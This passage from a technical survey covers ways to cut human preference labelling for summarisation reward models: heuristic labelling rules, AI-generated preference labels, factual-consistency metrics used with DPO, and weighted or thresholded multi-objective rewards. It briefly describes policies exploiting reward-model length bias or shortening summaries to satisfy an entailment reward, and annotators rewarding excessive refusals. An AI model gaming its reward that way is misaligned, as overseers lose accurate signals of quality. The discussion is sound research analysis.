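The formula assumes that errors are random, but a rule makes the same mistake every time. Suppose people prefer the longer summary in 70% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer summary is then 70% accurate. If the other 30% of its labels were random errors, a reward model could learn people's real preferences from enough pairs. But a model trained on this rule's labels would learn only that longer is better, and its accuracy would stay at 70% however many pairs were added. This could explain the fall on the rescored data, where the length rule was 67% accurate.

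Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show how much easier random errors are to correct. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after reversing 40% of the labels at random. By the formula above, those labels were worth about 400 clean ones. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 out of 1. Their version, which corrects for the random errors, reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels.

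Adding more rules does not solve the problem if they make the same errors. A longer reply tends to repeat more words and contain more numbers, so three rules can vote for it just because it is long. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five rules always vote together and are right half the time, while five others err independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that ignores the dependence estimates that the five identical rules are perfect and the other five are no better than chance.

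Something similar may have inflated the confidence scores on HH-RLHF. If all nine rules voted for the same reply and their errors were independent, their measured accuracies would justify a confidence of about 85%. Yet the label model gave 15,810 pairs a confidence of at least 98.5%. The scores may still help to rank pairs, but they are not realistic probabilities.

None of the rules checks facts. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks when Nebraska joined the union, and the label model ranks the reply "What year?" above the correct answer, 1867. It could make the same kind of mistake with the library notice. The plain and false summaries have the same length, reading ease and count of numbers. Only the vocabulary rule distinguishes them, and it favours the false one, which repeats the word "the". Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest adding a fact-checking model as a rule, but note that this would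 be expensive and no longer a simple heuristic.

### Ranking the criteria instead of counting votes

When rules vote on which output is better, several minor rules can outweigh an important one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by having a person rank the criteria by importance. A program then compares two outputs on the top criterion. If the scores differ by more than a set margin, usually one standard deviation, the better output wins. Otherwise the program moves to the next criterion, and it discards the pair if no criterion separates the two. The labels are used to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, or the policy directly with DPO.

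Suppose the person ranks consistency first and coverage second. The plain summary then beats the false one on consistency. It ties with the copied one on consistency but beats it on coverage because it also mentions the six weeks. So one ranking by a person is enough to put the plain summary first. The method would do poorly when a consistency metric is wrong, because any difference above the margin decides the pair and lower criteria cannot correct it. It also has no built-in way to detect a wrong ranking from comparisons.

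The team tested the method on Phi-2, a small language model, using a dataset of instructions and replies already rated for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Averaged over four automatic judges, the trained model beat its starting version 64.6% of the time. A model trained on a weighted sum of the same ratings, with weights decreasing in the same order, did so 57.1% of the time. But the team used DPO with the ranking and REINFORCE with the weighted sum, so the training algorithm could explain the difference. The ratings came with the dataset, so the experiment does not measure any saving in annotation. Bukharin and colleagues expect human comparisons to be more informative, and recommend their method when those are too expensive.

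### Tests on summaries since 2025

Hauptvogel and colleagues did not train a policy with their reward models. A small gain in F1 might not improve the text a policy writes, especially if the policy learns to exploit the reward model's bias towards longer text. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on summaries, and the recent tests on summaries use language models instead of hand-written rules. Work on the rules continues with *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), which generates labelling functions automatically but still combines them with Snorkel.

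*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model to label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. Where the reward model's scores contradict a label, the label is likely to be wrong. The method reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly, sends doubtful pairs to people, and repeats the process with the corrected data. This targets systematic errors, which more labels from the same source would reinforce.

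On TL;DR and HH-RLHF, the team reports matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. For the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI released, that would be about 4,000 to 4,500 comparisons. OpenAI's scaling curve suggests that a reward model trained on a random sample of that size, with no automatic labels, would lose only about 4 percentage points of accuracy. To match full annotation, the automatic labels and the targeting together would therefore need to recover about 4 points.

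Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on 30% of the human comparisons and use it to label the other 70%. A larger model then learns from those labels through DPO, with each pair's loss multiplied by

$$C = 2(P - 0.5)$$

where P is the small model's confidence in its label. If P is a realistic probability, C equals 2p − 1, the factor by which errors shrink the signal, so labels that are close to guesses have almost no influence.

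On TL;DR, the resulting policy outscored its starting version 64.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a policy trained on human labels. Each figure comes from a single run scored by a reward model. The two policies started from different versions, each fine-tuned on the summaries that its own labels favoured, so the percentages may not be directly comparable. Afzali and colleagues do not list a policy trained directly on the 30% of human comparisons among their main baselines. In a dataset the size of OpenAI's, 30% would be about 19,000 comparisons, which might have been enough without automatic labels.

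## Automatic labels in place of human comparisons

Hauptvogel and colleagues used rules to extend existing labels. If automatic labels were accurate enough, a developer could do without human comparisons. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025) tried this with two factual-consistency metrics and DPO in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*.

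### Pairs on which two metrics agree

The model being trained generates two summaries of each document. Both can come from beam search, which extends several likely word sequences in parallel and ranks the finished ones by probability. Alternatively, one can come from beam search and the other from greedy decoding, which always adds the most probable next word. Either way, the two summaries are usually very similar, so a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect a difference in facts than in style.

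SummaC, the entailment metric described earlier, scores both summaries. So does SBERTScore, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers, finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence, and averages the similarities:

$$\text{SBERTScore}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y}\max_{d \in x}\cos(s,d)$$

Here |y| is the number of sentences in the summary, and the cosine is 1 for identical sentences. The two metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues record only which summary in a pair each metric ranks higher. If both metrics rank the same summary higher, the pair becomes training data for DPO; otherwise, the filter discards it.

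The table applies the filter to the library notice. The corrected summary is the false one with "months" changed to "weeks". The scores are invented, except that a copied sentence always has a similarity of 1.

| Pair | SBERTScore | SummaC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, false | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.10 | Keep, corrected wins |
| Plain, false | 0.74, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.10 | Discard |
| Plain, copied | 0.74, 1.00 | 0.35, 0.97 | Keep, copied wins |

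The method is designed for pairs like the corrected and false summaries, which differ only in one factual word. With the plain and false summaries, the filter discards SummaC's label even though it is correct. Of the plain and copied summaries, both metrics give the higher score to the one that leaves out the roof and the six weeks. Neither metric rewards coverage, so their agreement is not evidence of which summary is more useful.

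In a test on 1,000 pairs, the filter discarded between 27% and 37%, depending on the model and dataset. If the metrics are equally accurate, make independent errors and disagree on 30% of pairs, each identifies the more consistent summary about 82% of the time, and they are right 95% of the time when they agree. Under the earlier formula for noisy labels, 1,000 labels from one metric would be worth about 400 perfect ones, and the 700 that pass the filter would be worth about 570.

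The benefit is smaller if the metrics share errors. They could still disagree on 30% of pairs while both making the same mistake on another 15%, and then only 79% of the remaining labels would be right. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to determine whether the metrics share errors.

### Results for four models

Ye and colleagues trained BART-large (406 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used TL;DR and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. The table gives scores out of 100 on AlignScore, another factual-consistency metric. The last column shows how often a ChatGPT judge preferred the metric-trained model's summary to one from a model trained on human preferences.

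| Model | XSum: start | XSum: metric labels | TL;DR: start | TL;DR: human preferences | TL;DR: metric labels | Wins over human-preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| LLaMA | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | Not tested | 90.9 | Not tested |

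BART gained 24.7 points on XSum, while the two newer models gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points across the two datasets. The reference summaries probably explain much of this difference. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that the rest of the article supports only 20% of XSum's references. BART and GPT-J had been fine-tuned on those references and had probably learned to add unsupported details. LLaMA and DeepSeek received only an instruction to summarise, so training had less to correct. The smallest gains are also slightly inflated, because each model was trained on two types of pair and the reported results are for the type that gave better factuality.

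Like SummaC, AlignScore relies on an entailment classifier and matches each part of the summary with the best-supporting part of the source. A model that learned to exploit SummaC's mistakes could therefore score higher on AlignScore without becoming more accurate. But SBERTScore doesn't use an entailment classifier, and training BART on its labels alone still raised BART's AlignScore on XSum to 71.4 or 75.0, depending on the type of pair. With SummaC's labels alone, it reached 79.7 or 81.7. Errors shared with AlignScore may explain some of the extra gain from SummaC, but they cannot easily explain the whole improvement. ChatGPT also rated more summaries as error-free after training, though no human readers checked them.

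Using two metrics made training more reliable. Of the 32 runs that used one metric, 13 ended below the starting model's AlignScore. All 16 runs with both metrics ended above it, even without the filter. Adding the filter raised the score in 11 of the 16, with the largest gain for BART on XSum, from 78.5 to 86.6. It lowered the score in the other five, including every BART and GPT-J run on TL;DR.

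### A fixed rule that beam search wins

An earlier method used neither metrics nor people to choose the better summary in each pair. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, assumed that a beam-search summary is always better than one sampled at random from the same model. With GPT-J on TL;DR, they sampled at such a high temperature that the rejected summaries were often close to nonsense, with an average AlignScore of 25. The assumption was therefore nearly always right, and DPO training on the pairs raised AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6.

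The rule failed when Choi and colleagues replaced the random summaries with greedy ones. AlignScore fell to 52.0 and ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9, which means the summaries shared almost no wording with the references. Choi and colleagues suggested that the two summaries in each pair were too similar for the model to learn from.

Ye and colleagues attributed the collapse to mislabelled pairs. Beam search is more consistent than greedy decoding on average, but often not for a particular document, so the fixed rule gets many similar pairs wrong. They trained BART on beam-search and greedy summaries of XSum articles. The fixed rule lowered AlignScore from 61.9 to 36.3, while the labels from the two metrics raised it to 86.1, so similarity alone cannot explain the collapse.

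However, the fixed rule was designed to compare very different summaries, and its main results in the 2025 paper come only from similar ones. In a fairer comparison, which uses randomly sampled summaries for both methods, the gap is much smaller, with the fixed rule scoring 66.4 and the metric labels 72.0.

Choi and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 of their model's summaries with those of a DPO model trained on human preferences. They chose 50 pairs in which AlignScore strongly favoured their model and 50 in which it strongly favoured the DPO model. People preferred the new model's summary in 51 pairs, but this doesn't estimate how often it would win on ordinary posts because of how the pairs were chosen. People agreed with AlignScore in 69 pairs and chose the summary it rated less consistent in the other 31, even though the scores differed clearly.

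### Entailment as a direct reward

Roit and colleagues used an entailment classifier's output directly as the reward instead of turning it into pairs:

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. With α at 0.1, training an 11-billion-parameter model on XSum raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 64% to 95%.

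Human ratings confirmed that the new model was better, but they also showed that the classifier accepted far too many summaries. Three people rated each of 100 summaries. They judged 27% of the original model's summaries to be fully supported by the article, and 57% of the new model's. This gain was almost as large as the gain measured by the classifier. Most of the errors in the 39 summaries that a majority of readers rejected were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. He did hold that post, so the classifier may have relied on background knowledge.

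The new summaries were also shorter, averaging 17.7 tokens (words or parts of words), down from 21.7. Of the 60 changes the team studied that altered the classifier's output, 27 left out a detail. Readers did not seem to mind, rating 78% of the new summaries as covering the important points, up from 62%, and 61% as concise, up from 35%.

The same reward worked badly with a 220-million-parameter model, which learned to write summaries half as long as the references. Ye and colleagues report a similar problem in early trials that used metric scores directly as rewards. The policy often lost its ability to summarise unless both it and the metric's model were large. This never happened with their DPO method.

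### Factual consistency against overall preference

On TL;DR, training on human preferences lowered AlignScore by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for LLaMA. Yet the ChatGPT judge preferred these models' summaries to those of the metric-trained versions, which won only 39% to 43% of comparisons on 500 posts. The standard error was about 2.2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge's stated reasons were mostly about detail, and the metric-trained models had reduced the risk of error by including less information.

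These results suggest combining the two signals, because human comparisons can penalise summaries for omissions that a metric tends to miss, and a metric can detect false details that a hurried reader overlooks. A model trained on both might keep the extra detail that the judge liked while dropping claims that the post does not support.

No model in the experiment learned from both automatic labels and human comparisons, so the results do not show that combining them would work. The two signals might conflict over every detail, and the combined model could be mediocre on both measures. The team did not vary the number of human comparisons either, so we cannot tell whether automatic labels would reduce the number needed. Both measures are also proxies. AlignScore shares a method with a training metric, and ChatGPT was trained on human preferences, so it may favour models trained the same way.

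The conflict may also be weaker than it appears in the table. The GPT-J model trained on human preferences was a publicly released one, trained with PPO. Choi and colleagues also found that it had a low AlignScore, 83.1 against 89.2 for the starting model, but this is not independent evidence because they tested the same model. When they trained GPT-J on OpenAI's human comparisons with DPO instead, the score fell only to 88.1. Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted 94.6% of the published summaries from one of OpenAI's models trained on comparisons, compared with 94.1% of the summaries from their own conventionally trained model. Training on human preferences therefore need not make a summariser much less consistent, and some of the loss probably comes from how the developers trained particular models.

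### Preference labels from a language model

A prompted language model can judge coverage and style in addition to consistency. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared labels from such a model directly with human ones. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used PaLM 2 L, a large Google model from 2023, and gave it a post, two summaries and a definition of a good summary similar to the one OpenAI's labellers used. PaLM 2 first wrote an explanation of which summary was better, and the team then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2".

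The order of the summaries affected the answer. When the team swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L still chose the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest model in the family did so in 56%. The team therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the plain summary of the library notice received a probability of 0.7 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, its label would be 0.6. The reward model then learned to predict these averaged probabilities.

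Lee and colleagues trained one small summariser with this reward model and another with a reward model based on OpenAI's human comparisons. Human judges compared their summaries.

| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

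Based on these results, AI labels were roughly as useful as human ones and much cheaper, at an estimated 6 cents each compared with 67 cents, using 2023 prices. The adjustment for length matters because both trained models wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the starting model's.

The method still used some human labels, because the team chose its prompt by testing different versions against 3,000 to 4,000 existing human comparisons. Labels from the best prompt matched the human choice in 78% of them. The test included only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident, which are easier, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 73% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's labellers and researchers.

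The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human comparisons (74.2% compared with 79.3%). On OpenAI's scaling curve, a loss of 5.1 points corresponds to training on about one twenty-fifth of the comparisons, if the curve extends that far. By accuracy alone, a few thousand human comparisons might have matched the full set of AI labels. But accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the final summariser. A simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%), yet people preferred summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

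The team also trained a reward model on both kinds of label. The resulting summariser beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used the full human dataset, which left little for the AI labels to add.

### Whether newer models can replace human labellers

Nobody appears to have published a similar head-to-head test on summaries using language models from 2025 or 2026. Today's models are far more capable than PaLM 2, but recent studies of their judgements and summaries give reasons for caution.

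*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that language models prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two share few words. Models of various sizes showed this preference, including for summaries written by smaller models. This bias might do little harm when both summaries in a pair come from the same policy, but it would matter more in a dataset like OpenAI's, which includes comparisons with human references.

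Overall preference is also a poor substitute for separate judgements of quality. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries written by humans and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, but trailed those two models by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. A single preference label mixes these qualities, so a labeller that matched people's overall choices perfectly could still reward fluency over accuracy.

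Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that simply adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias. Suppose an AI labeller picks the longer summary in 70% of 10,000 pairs, while people pick it in 60% of another 500. Pooling the labels gives 69.5%, so the human labels have almost no effect.

Their remedy is to have the AI label the human-judged pairs too and use the disagreements to correct the DPO loss. Leaving out an adjustment for differences between the two sets of summaries, the corrected loss is

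$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\text{AI}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell_j(\text{AI}) - \ell_j(\text{human})\big]$$

where ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair with the label given in brackets, N is the number of pairs labelled only by the AI, and n is the number that people also labelled. If the AI picks the longer summary in 70% of the human-judged pairs as well, the same correction applied to the percentages gives 70 − (70 − 60) = 60%, the human figure.

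The correction removes the bias, but it saves many human labels only if the AI agrees with people very often. In this example, with 78% agreement, the corrected percentage is about as precise as one based on 540 human labels, which is hardly better than using the 500 alone. With 90% agreement, it is as precise as one based on about 1,200. Xia and colleagues report, in tests that include summarisation, results close to those from training entirely on human labels.

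## Metric and rule scores added to a learned reward

Ye and colleagues' results suggested that a summariser might benefit from learning human preferences and factual consistency together. The most literal way to do this is to add automatic criteria to the learned score during policy training, as in the last of the four combinations described at the start. With several criteria, the reward before the KL penalty is

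$$r(x,y) + \sum_k \alpha_k\, c_k(x,y)$$

where each criterion c_k has its own weight α_k. Nath and colleagues also weighted automatic scores, but their reward had no part that read the text.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The right weight depends on the units of both scores, so a weight that works with one reward model can fail with another. Suppose, as before, that the reward model gives the false summary of the library notice 1.5 and the plain one 1.2, and that c is the share of supported claims, which is two thirds for the false summary and 1 for the plain one. The plain summary scores higher overall if α is above 0.9. Another reward model might rank the summaries in the same order but with gaps twice as large, and α would then have to exceed 1.8.

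*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a common remedy, which is to subtract the average from each score and divide by its standard deviation, so that every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the learned score averages 0.9 over many summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and consistency averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the total when consistency has weight w and the learned score has weight 1 − w.

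| Summary | Learned score, rescaled | Consistency, rescaled | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Copied | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| False | 1.20 | −0.67 | 0.83 | 0.27 | −0.29 |

At w = 0.2 the false summary ranks first. The plain summary overtakes it at about 0.26, and by 0.8 even the copied summary ranks above the false one.

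Rescaling makes weights easier to compare, but it does not determine how large the penalty for a factual error should be. If a pass/fail check accepts half of all summaries, its standard deviation is 0.5, so a failure scores 2 standard deviations below a pass. If it accepts 95% of them, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the gap is 4.6 standard deviations. The penalty more than doubles because errors are rarer, although each error is no more serious.

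### A sum or a threshold

In a sum, enough fluency can make up for any factual error. A threshold prevents this by ignoring the learned score until the summary passes a check:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \ge t \\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

r_min is lower than any score the reward model gives. When t is 1, the false summary gets r_min however well it reads, while the plain summary scores 1.2 and the copied one 0.4. The developer does not have to choose a weight, and the copied summary gets no extra reward for being easy to verify. The choice of t still matters, because the false summary would pass at 0.6.

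A metric's mistakes also do more harm when its scores are thresholded. Suppose a metric wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, and a summary passes only if the metric accepts every claim. An accurate summary with three claims would fail 14% of the time, and one with ten claims 40% of the time, so the policy would learn to make fewer claims. And if nearly all summaries fail early in training, the failing ones all get the same score, which gives the policy no information about which were closest to passing.

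When Yang and colleagues' model generates new training examples, a filter drops only those that fall at or below the 70th percentile on every reward. An unfaithful summary therefore stays if its preference score is in the top 30%. This is much more lenient than requiring a top-30% score on every reward. If two rewards were independent, the filter would keep 51% of summaries, whereas the stricter rule would keep 9%.

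### Preference and faithfulness rewards for summaries

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reuters news and Reddit posts. One reward followed OpenAI's summarisation work and favoured completeness, while the other assessed factuality. They trained a series of models on weighted sums of the two rewards and plotted each model's average scores. The best models form a trade-off curve, along which neither score can rise without the other falling.

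Each point on that curve needs its own training run. As a cheaper alternative, Rame and colleagues trained one model on each reward and averaged the two models' parameters:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Parameter averaging needs only two training runs to trace a curve as λ moves from 0 to 1. The comparison used the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The weighted sum did slightly better than parameter averaging on news (0.340 against 0.367) and slightly worse on Reddit (1.186 against 1.176). Parameter averaging therefore saves computing time with little loss of quality, but it does not reduce the number of comparisons needed to train the preference reward.

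Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B without reinforcement learning. They scored existing summaries on each reward, wrote the scores into the prompts, and trained the model to produce summaries that matched those scores. A user can then ask for high scores on whichever qualities matter most. On 14,900 Reddit posts and their summaries, this method gave a better trade-off between preference and faithfulness than either the weighted sum or parameter averaging. In a separate test on assistant conversations, it took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for the weighted sum.

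The models' different starting points may explain some of the difference in quality. The original Llama-2 scored well on faithfulness but poorly on preference, and conventional fine-tuning on preferred summaries reversed this. The weighted-sum models started from the fine-tuned version and struggled to recover the lost faithfulness, while Yang and colleagues' method started from the original. A weighted sum applied to the original model might have done better.

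*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares all these methods on Reddit posts, along with a new one that predicts suitable weights for each post. The table gives average reward-model scores (higher is better) with equal weights on the two rewards.

| Method | Preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.78 | −0.66 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.35 | −0.21 |
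| Preference Orchestrator | 1.46 | −0.19 |

The new method's lead over Rewards-in-Context is small. Its 0.02 advantage on faithfulness, measured on 2,000 test posts, is about the size of the sampling error if the scores have a standard deviation near 1. The weighted-sum baseline's results also need checking, because the paper reports exactly the same preference and faithfulness scores for it with three rewards as with two, and adding a third reward should have changed them at least slightly.

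In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) combined human labels with an easily computed criterion, summary length. They took 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries with human quality labels and gave each pair a second label that favoured the shorter summary. The two labels favoured different summaries in 60% of pairs.

An ordinary weighted sum handles such conflicts badly. Let m be the DPO margin, the amount by which the policy favours the summary that people chose. If the human label has weight w and the length label 1 − w, the loss on a conflicting pair is

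$$-w \log \sigma(m) - (1-w) \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss is smallest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = w. With w at 0.8, training pushes the policy towards a moderate preference for the human choice (m = 1.39). With equal weights the best margin is 0, so the policy is trained to prefer neither summary in 60% of the dataset.

Chen and colleagues instead adjust each training step towards changes that help both goals. Suppose a model has two adjustable settings. Raising the first by one unit improves quality by 4 but worsens conciseness by 2, and raising the second by one unit improves both by 1. An equally weighted step raises each setting by one unit, which improves quality by 5 but worsens conciseness by 1. With the correction strength of 0.4 that the team used for its summarisers, the step raises the first setting by 0.49 units and the second by 1.25, which improves quality by about 3.2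 and conciseness by about 0.3. The team also caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the user chose for that goal, so that the correction doesn't favour a minor goal too much.

In tests with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, this method gave a better trade-off between quality and conciseness than two other methods at all five weightings. The team measured how strongly each model favoured the right summary in 2,000 existing pairs, which does not show how long the models' own summaries were. The method also did better on the trade-off between quality and faithfulness, which the team tested by generating new summaries and having two judge models score them.

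These experiments provide little evidence about whether adding metric or rule scores reduces the need for human labels. Rame and colleagues and Yang and colleagues downloaded reward models that were already trained, so they didn't vary the number of human comparisons used to train them. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same human labels. The trade-off curves are also based on automatic scores, and readers might not notice or like the differences between points on them.

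### AutoRule: rules extracted from preferences

Developers can specify criteria such as faithfulness and length in advance. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) instead uses a language model to extract criteria from preference data. Wang and Xiong tested this method on general instruction following, not on summarisation.

They asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, to justify the preferred reply in each of 256 pairs from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-R1 then turned each chain of reasoning into rules and merged duplicates, which left only 1% to 2% of the rules. One remaining rule, "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation," would suit summarisation well, and the false summary of the library notice would break it.

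During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, checked every reply against each rule and answered yes or no. If s is the share of rules that a reply satisfied, the reward before the KL penalty was

$$r(x,y) + 10\,s(x,y) - 7.5$$

Wang and Xiong chose these numbers to make the rule score roughly the same size as the learned score. Satisfying one more rule in ten adds 1 point to the reward. Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the −7.5, so only the factor of 10 affects training.

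They sampled two replies per prompt, so the division also removes the size of the gap between the scores. The better reply always gets the same positive value and the worse one the same negative value. The rules therefore affect the training signal only when they change which reply scores higher, as the consistency weight did for the library summaries.

The table compares Llama-3-8B models trained with the same learned reward. AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. UltraFeedback figures are win rates against the starting model, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Language models did all the judging.

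| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | 15.1% | 75.9% | 7.68 |
| Learned score, training settings tuned to control length | 16.8% | 75.9% | 7.40 |
| Learned score with length penalty | 16.2% | 76.1% | 7.29 |
| Learned score with rules | 21.6% | 77.2% | 7.85 |

The clearest gain is on AlpacaEval, where the 28.6% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the best baseline and amounts to 4.8 percentage points. The gain on UltraFeedback, the source of the rules, was only about 1 point. For MT-Bench, Wang and Xiong extracted separate rules from half of its 80 questions and tested on the other half.

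Matching the scales seems to have been essential. In two variants that the text describes as lacking this step, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the baselines. One of these variants also dropped an instruction that only concise replies can satisfy a rule. The labels in the results table do not match the text, so it is unclear which change lowered the win rate more. The conciseness instruction may itself have helped on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

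All four models used a reward model trained on the same filtered set of about 33,000 comparisons, so the experiment measured the improvement in quality for the same number of labels. The rules might also reduce the number of labels needed, because 256 comparisons were enough to produce useful ones. But Wang and Xiong did not repeat the test with smaller sets, and any reduction would again be in GPT-4's labels.

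### Choosing the weights

One way to choose a weight is to train a policy with each candidate weight and ask people which policy writes best. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons, so testing five weights against a baseline would take about 2,000, more than twice as many as the Flipkart team had in total. Fitting the weights to existing comparisons, much as the Flipkart team did, requires less annotation.

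In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI worked on how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests. They wrote a policy for the chatbot's behaviour and broke it into yes/no statements such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, which gave 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response the policy called for. The team added a weighted sum of these features to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and fitted the weights to synthetic comparisons.

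For each prompt, they generated replies whose ranking the policy already determined. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and a reply with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward, including the learned score, ranked the replies correctly. This also solves the scale problem, because fitting makes the weights as large as needed to outweigh the learned score.

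A developer could do something similar for summaries by deliberately inserting errors. If the plain summary of the library notice must score higher than the false one, then α > 0.9, and no human comparison is needed. The method works less well when nobody knows the correct order in advance. OpenAI could use its policy to decide which refusal was better, but no such policy determines how much detail a reader would give up for a shorter summary.

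The team in this project used 518 human-labelled replies to improve the prompts for the model that checked the statements, not to fit the weights. People judged each reply on every relevant statement, so the number of judgements was several times the number of replies. Average accuracy on the labelled replies was 44% for the smallest checking model tested and 94% for the largest.

On an F1 score that balances safety against unnecessary refusals, the model trained with the rules reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The human data had therefore made the balance worse. Mu and colleagues explain that vague instructions can lead annotators to reward excessive caution. Some annotators had also favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The rules beat a flawed set of human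 labels, but these scores do not show how many good labels the rules could replace.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without fitting them to any comparisons. They also worked on safety, with ten rules and a language model that rated each reply on every rule. They noticed that rules whose ratings were spread more evenly across the scale agreed less often with human choices. Across the ten rules, the correlation between this spread, measured as entropy H, and accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.96. They therefore gave rule k the weight

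$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

Li and colleagues report that this weighting beat equal weights and several other baselines on a safety benchmark. But a rule with evenly spread scores can still be informative. If half the summaries are bad, a consistency check that accepts every good summary and rejects every bad one gets a low weight, because its answers have the highest entropy possible for a yes/no check. A developer would need some human comparisons to find out whether rules with evenly spread scores tend to be less informative for summaries.

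Liu and colleagues' method has a related weakness. To teach their network which weights suit a post, they score the summary that people preferred on each reward and give the most weight to the reward with the highest score:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a preferred summary scores 1 on general preference and −1 on faithfulness. With τ at 1, general preference gets a weight of 0.88 and faithfulness only 0.12, although unfaithfulness is the summary's main problem. A high score shows that the summary is good in some respect, but not that people chose it for that reason. To identify the reason, the method would also have to take the rejected summary into account.

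### Checklists for each text

A fixed rule such as "include the important facts" leaves the checking model to decide which facts are important. A rubric written for one prompt can list them. For the library notice, the rubric might check whether the summary gives the closing date, states that the closure lasts six weeks, and mentions the roof. The plain summary would pass all three checks, the false summary two, and the copied summary one. Unlike a consistency metric, the checklist penalises omissions. Code could check some items, such as a word limit or the presence of "3 March", while others need a language model.

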